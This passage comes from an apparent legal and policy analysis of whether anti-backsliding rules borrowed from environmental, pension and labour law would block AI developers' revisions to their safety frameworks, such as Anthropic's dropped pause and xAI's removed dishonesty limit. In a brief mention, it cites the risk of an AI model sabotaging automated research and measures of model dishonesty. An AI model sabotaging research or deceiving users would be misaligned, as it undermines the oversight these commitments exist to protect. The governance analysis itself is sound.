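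| Anthropic's dropped pause | Probably blocked | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably blocked | Blocked if the floor requires a halt |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Blocked only below the floor |
| Google DeepMind's lost "2x" | Probably blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Probably blocked | Blocked if the floor sets an earlier threshold |
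| xAI's lost dishonesty limit | Probably blocked | Probably blocked for existing models | Blocked | Probably allowed | Probably blocked | Blocked if the floor limits dishonesty |

"Probably" and "unclear" mark results that a reasonable judge could decide differently. Most of these results depend on how one reads a few words in the old and new texts.

### Comparing the old and new wording

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised controls against "most insider risk". Version 2.2 (2025) promised controls only against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, the standard excludes the risk from even an ordinary engineer with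 routine access.

The new wording is clearer than the old but weaker. Anthropic could reply that the standard still covers most insiders, because few employees can access the weights. But the old promise was about most of the risk, and those few employees presumably account for most of it.

In the passages Zhu quotes, Google DeepMind's old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace of research would have crossed the old threshold before anyone used it that way, but it crosses the new one only after the acceleration has happened. The change to the number is immaterial under Zhu's own coding rules, because "2x" was only an example and changing it did not alter the rule.

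Outsiders can verify an observed acceleration more easily than a predicted one, as Google DeepMind might argue, but a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards in advance. A permit-style lock would therefore probably block the revision even if the judge ignored the missing number.

xAI had planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks, but instead it replaced its 50% limit on the MASK honesty test with a general standard of acceptable risk. A judge might allow this, because the new standard could be stricter in practice. However, a lock would be easy to escape if a developer could replace any number with its own judgement. A court would probably make xAI show that the new standard excluded every model the old limit had excluded.

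The dropped pause commitment has the least certain baseline. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision. By version 2.2, the explicit promise to pause training covered only the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic began applying in May 2025.

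The commitment that remained in February 2026 was mainly a promise about higher thresholds. Anthropic had said it would identify the necessary safeguards "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". This promise is probably best read as a constraint in itself, since Anthropic could not proceed without first deciding what safety required, though one could argue that there was no defined standard left to lower. If the baseline were the strictest version so far, the change would be compared with version 1.0, and Anthropic would find it much harder to defend.

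OpenAI's competitor clause is simpler. It made a commitment conditional, and the Clean Water Act has no exception for a rival's looser permit.

### Promises about models that do not exist yet

Pension law lets an employer reduce the benefits that employees will earn from future work, and most of these commitments resemble benefits not yet earned. When Anthropic changed its insider footnote, it wrote that all its models were still at ASL-2, the level below the one the footnote concerned. When OpenAI added its competitor clause, its evaluations suggested that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks. A rule that protected only released models would have allowed both revisions.

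The rule would probably have caught xAI's revision, because xAI's promise of "maintaining" a dishonesty rate below the limit suggests a continuing duty for models that customers already use. But if the limit was only a test to pass before release, the duty ended once a model passed, and xAI could remove the limit.

The result depends on when protection accrues. Suppose a developer publishes a promise in January, starts training a model in March, weakens the promise in May and releases the model in August. If protection accrues on release, the weaker promise applies. If it accrues when training starts, the January promise covers this model but not models whose training starts after the May change. If it accrues on publication, the January promise covers this model and every later one, so weakening it has no effect.

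Starting from the training date seems a sensible compromise. It would probably reverse the result for the insider footnote, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 later the same month, so the model that needed it almost certainly existed already. It would also matter for OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical capability. OpenAI did not delete that promise, but a rule based on release dates would have allowed it to do so while Astra was still in training.

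A developer could get around the training date by weakening its framework the day before training began. It could also dispute what counts as a new model, since developers keep training old ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a preliminary check for whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. One criterion was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. A regulator could use this check to decide whether a model is new, but Anthropic called the measure of effective compute an open research question, so the test would need regular revision.

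The pension analogy also has a deeper problem, because much of a safety framework's value lies in its promises about future models. The ozone ruling is a better analogy because it concerned fees that no polluter yet owed. The same reasoning would protect Anthropic's pause commitment even though no model had triggered it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws something like the pension distinction, protecting existing safeguards while leaving Anthropic free to decide on later ones. It commits Anthropic to keep its ASL-3 protections and "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", but makes no such promise about its recommendations for the whole industry. Unlike a pension plan, Anthropic can also delete the promise about existing protections.

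### New information as an excuse

If applied to AI developers, the Clean Water Act's exception for new information could allow almost any weakening of a commitment, because the science is young and a developer can nearly always point to a recent experiment or a changed view of how an attack would happen.

The result for Anthropic's insider footnote depends heavily on what counts as information. The old wording was still in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, and Anthropic replaced it about six weeks later. In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the biological threat required many people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a method of defeating a model's safeguards generally) was more likely than theft to give them one. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main risk from automated AI research was sabotage by the AI itself.

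Anthropic cited no new finding to support these arguments, so the revision would not qualify for the new-information exception and the lock would block it. The first argument is also open to an obvious objection, since an employee who stole the weights and published them would give many people an unguarded model.

The exception for technical mistakes might help Anthropic more. Anthropic essentially argued that the standard should never have covered these insiders. If a judge accepted that as a mistake and not a change of mind, the lock would allow the revision. But reconsidering how many insiders to guard against is less clearly a mistake than misplacing a decimal point in a copper limit.

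Anthropic had more new information when it dropped the pause, but its biology test results were ambiguous and did not show that the old safeguards were unnecessary. Its collective-action argument concerned careless rivals, but Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", so the argument rested on a forecast. The permit exceptions do not cover forecasts or competitors' behaviour.

The Clean Water Act also excludes new test methods from the exception. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from switching to an easier test and using the results to justify weaker safeguards. It could also tie the developer to an obsolete test. A workable version would let developers add stricter tests freely but require them to justify removing old ones.

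Some corrections should be allowed. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic made a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt autonomously a trigger for stronger safeguards. It later explained that it had wanted "some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. It decided that those capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 protection, and made them a checkpoint for further testing. A ban on backsliding with no exceptions would have preserved a threshold that Anthropic itself regarded as a placeholder.

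A narrower exception could allow a change when evidence shows that the risk is lower than the developer thought or that a safeguard does not work, but not because the safeguard is expensive or rivals lack it. The developer would have to let an outside body examine the evidence before the change took effect. Google DeepMind and xAI would fail this test because neither gave a reason for its change. xAI might pass if it publicly showed that MASK was a poor measure of dangerous dishonesty.

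### Trading one commitment for several others

In version 3.0, Anthropic added 26 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 56. The legal rules differ on whether the additions can compensate for those changes. The EU's clause on fixed-term work may let improvements elsewhere offset a loss, but under the American duty to bargain the overall balance is irrelevant.

Counting changes is a poor way to judge whether revisions weaken a policy overall. Across xAI's four revisions, Zhu recorded 43 weakenings or removals, 23 strengthenings and 22 additions. Under a rule based on these totals, the revisions would not count as regression, because the strengthenings and additions outnumber the weakenings and removals by 45 to 43. Yet during the same period xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty and its commitment to external testing of its safeguards.

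A like-for-like rule, similar to the one for substitute controls in American air-quality law, would work better. The developer could replace a commitment only with one that addressed the same risk, served the same function and was as easy to check.

One of Anthropic's substitutions might pass the test. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0 instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and an additional discussion whenever Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Zhu coded this change as a weakening because it removed the trigger based on effective compute. A regulator could reasonably accept it as a substitute, since Anthropic must still review risks at regular intervals and after a large increase in capability.

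The promise to delete a model's weights if Anthropic could not secure them adequately has no such counterpart. A Risk Report also cannot replace a pause by itself, because the public could learn from it that a model was dangerous and Anthropic could still train the next one.

Anthropic did add some constraints that resemble a pause more closely. If it decides to proceed largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. It also promised to delay development in two situations:

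- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

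Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors. But neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to hurry. The revision would therefore probably fail the like-for-like test, although a sympathetic judge might say that Anthropic had narrowed the pause instead of removing it.

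Offsetting would also let a developer replace an expensive safeguard with ten cheap promises to publish information. Requiring the developer to prove that each replacement is equivalent would help, as would keeping the old commitment in force until the replacement is ready. These measures would delay useful redesigns, particularly those that replace many small rules with one broad one.

### Notice that readers can understand

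The notice rule would have blocked Google DeepMind's revision, because the company said only that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. It would have allowed OpenAI's competitor clause, which the company explained in its changelog and in its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The announcement describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas the framework covers one that might "develop or release" such a system. A strict regulator could ask OpenAI to correct the announcement, but most readers would have understood the change.

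Anthropic's insider footnote is a closer case. The company published a redline and gave its reasons, which is much more than many developers do. However, its summary and changelog referred to "sophisticated insiders" without explaining that this meant anyone who could get access to the weights. An ordinary reader would take the phrase to mean a few unusually skilled spies. American pension law requires a notice that the average participant can understand, and Anthropic might have failed that standard.

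Anthropic explained the end of the pause at length, so the notice rule would probably have allowed it. Some doubt remains because Anthropic's own amendment procedure promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The changelog entry for version 3.0 only calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation. If the linked post counts as part of the log, the log covers the end of the pause but not many smaller changes. A regulator could accept the end of the pause and keep the commitments affected by those smaller changes in force until Anthropic explained the changes.

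xAI's case is the easiest, because it published nothing to assess. Zhu dates its last two revisions to 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026, so one came two days before California's law took effect and the other six months after. If xAI meets the law's size test and removing the dishonesty limit was a material modification, the company should have published a justification within 30 days. Zhu found none.

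### Effects, justifications and public minimums

A rule that required proof of a competitive advantage would have achieved almost nothing. A government challenging the insider footnote would need to show that the old wording would have delayed a launch or cost Anthropic money, and that evidence is inside the company. The pause had not been triggered when Anthropic removed it, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of its competitor clause.

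xAI is the best target, because one of its coding models had already scored well above the old limit. But xAI released that model while the limit was in force, so the release is evidence of a possible breach and not of an advantage from the later change. The complainant would need a newer model that the old limit would have kept off the market.

Two changes to the rule could reverse some of these results. If the law presumed an advantage, as the USMCA's labour chapter does, Anthropic and xAI would have to use their own records to show there was none. If the complainant had to prove only a competitive purpose, the pause and OpenAI's clause would probably count as breaches, because both companies wrote openly about rivals.

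Under the general principle, the outcomes would have been less certain and more open to argument, because a judge would ask whether each loss was significant and whether the developer had justified it. OpenAI's clause would probably survive, since it applies only within the capability area concerned and only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise. But it has no end date and OpenAI decides when the conditions are met, which would count against it. France's Conseil constitutionnel struck down a pesticide exemption that was similarly open-ended.

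Anthropic's reason for ending the pause was serious, but the change covered every future model and had no expiry date. A judge might accept the goal and still find the revision too broad. A ruling on the insider footnote is harder to predict, because that change was narrower and Anthropic gave specific reasons for it. It would depend on whether the judge believed that stolen weights added little to the risk of catastrophe.

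The floor would have worked without any comparison between old and new texts, but only for subjects the regulator had already covered. If it required protection against staff with access to model weights, Anthropic would still have had to provide that protection after editing its footnote; otherwise, the edit would have been lawful. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. Those recommendations could serve as a first draft of a floor, although their standard is mostly a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and a regulator would have to decide which arguments were strong enough.

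### What a court could order

Restoring the old text would work better for some of these revisions than for others. A court could strike out OpenAI's competitor clause and leave the rest of the framework unchanged. It could also restore the word "can" and the years 2020–2024 to Google DeepMind's threshold, which would then work as before.

Restoring Anthropic's old footnote would achieve less, because nobody had defined "most insider risk". The court would have to interpret the phrase or appoint an expert to do so, and Anthropic's later definition of people with access would be a useful starting point.

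The pause would be harder still. If a court restored version 2.2, Anthropic would again be bound by higher safety levels that it had never fully defined. It might then define them weakly, an option it considered and rejected when it wrote version 3.0. A better order would forbid Anthropic to train or deploy a model above the next threshold until an outside body had approved its definition of the safeguards. That would go beyond the original promise, which left the definition to Anthropic, so a court enforcing only the old text might lack the power to issue such an order.

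The court could keep xAI's 50% limit in force until the company published its reasons. If the limit really is unsuitable for coding models, xAI could ask for an exemption for those models, much as American manufacturers can seek hardship relief from an efficiency standard.
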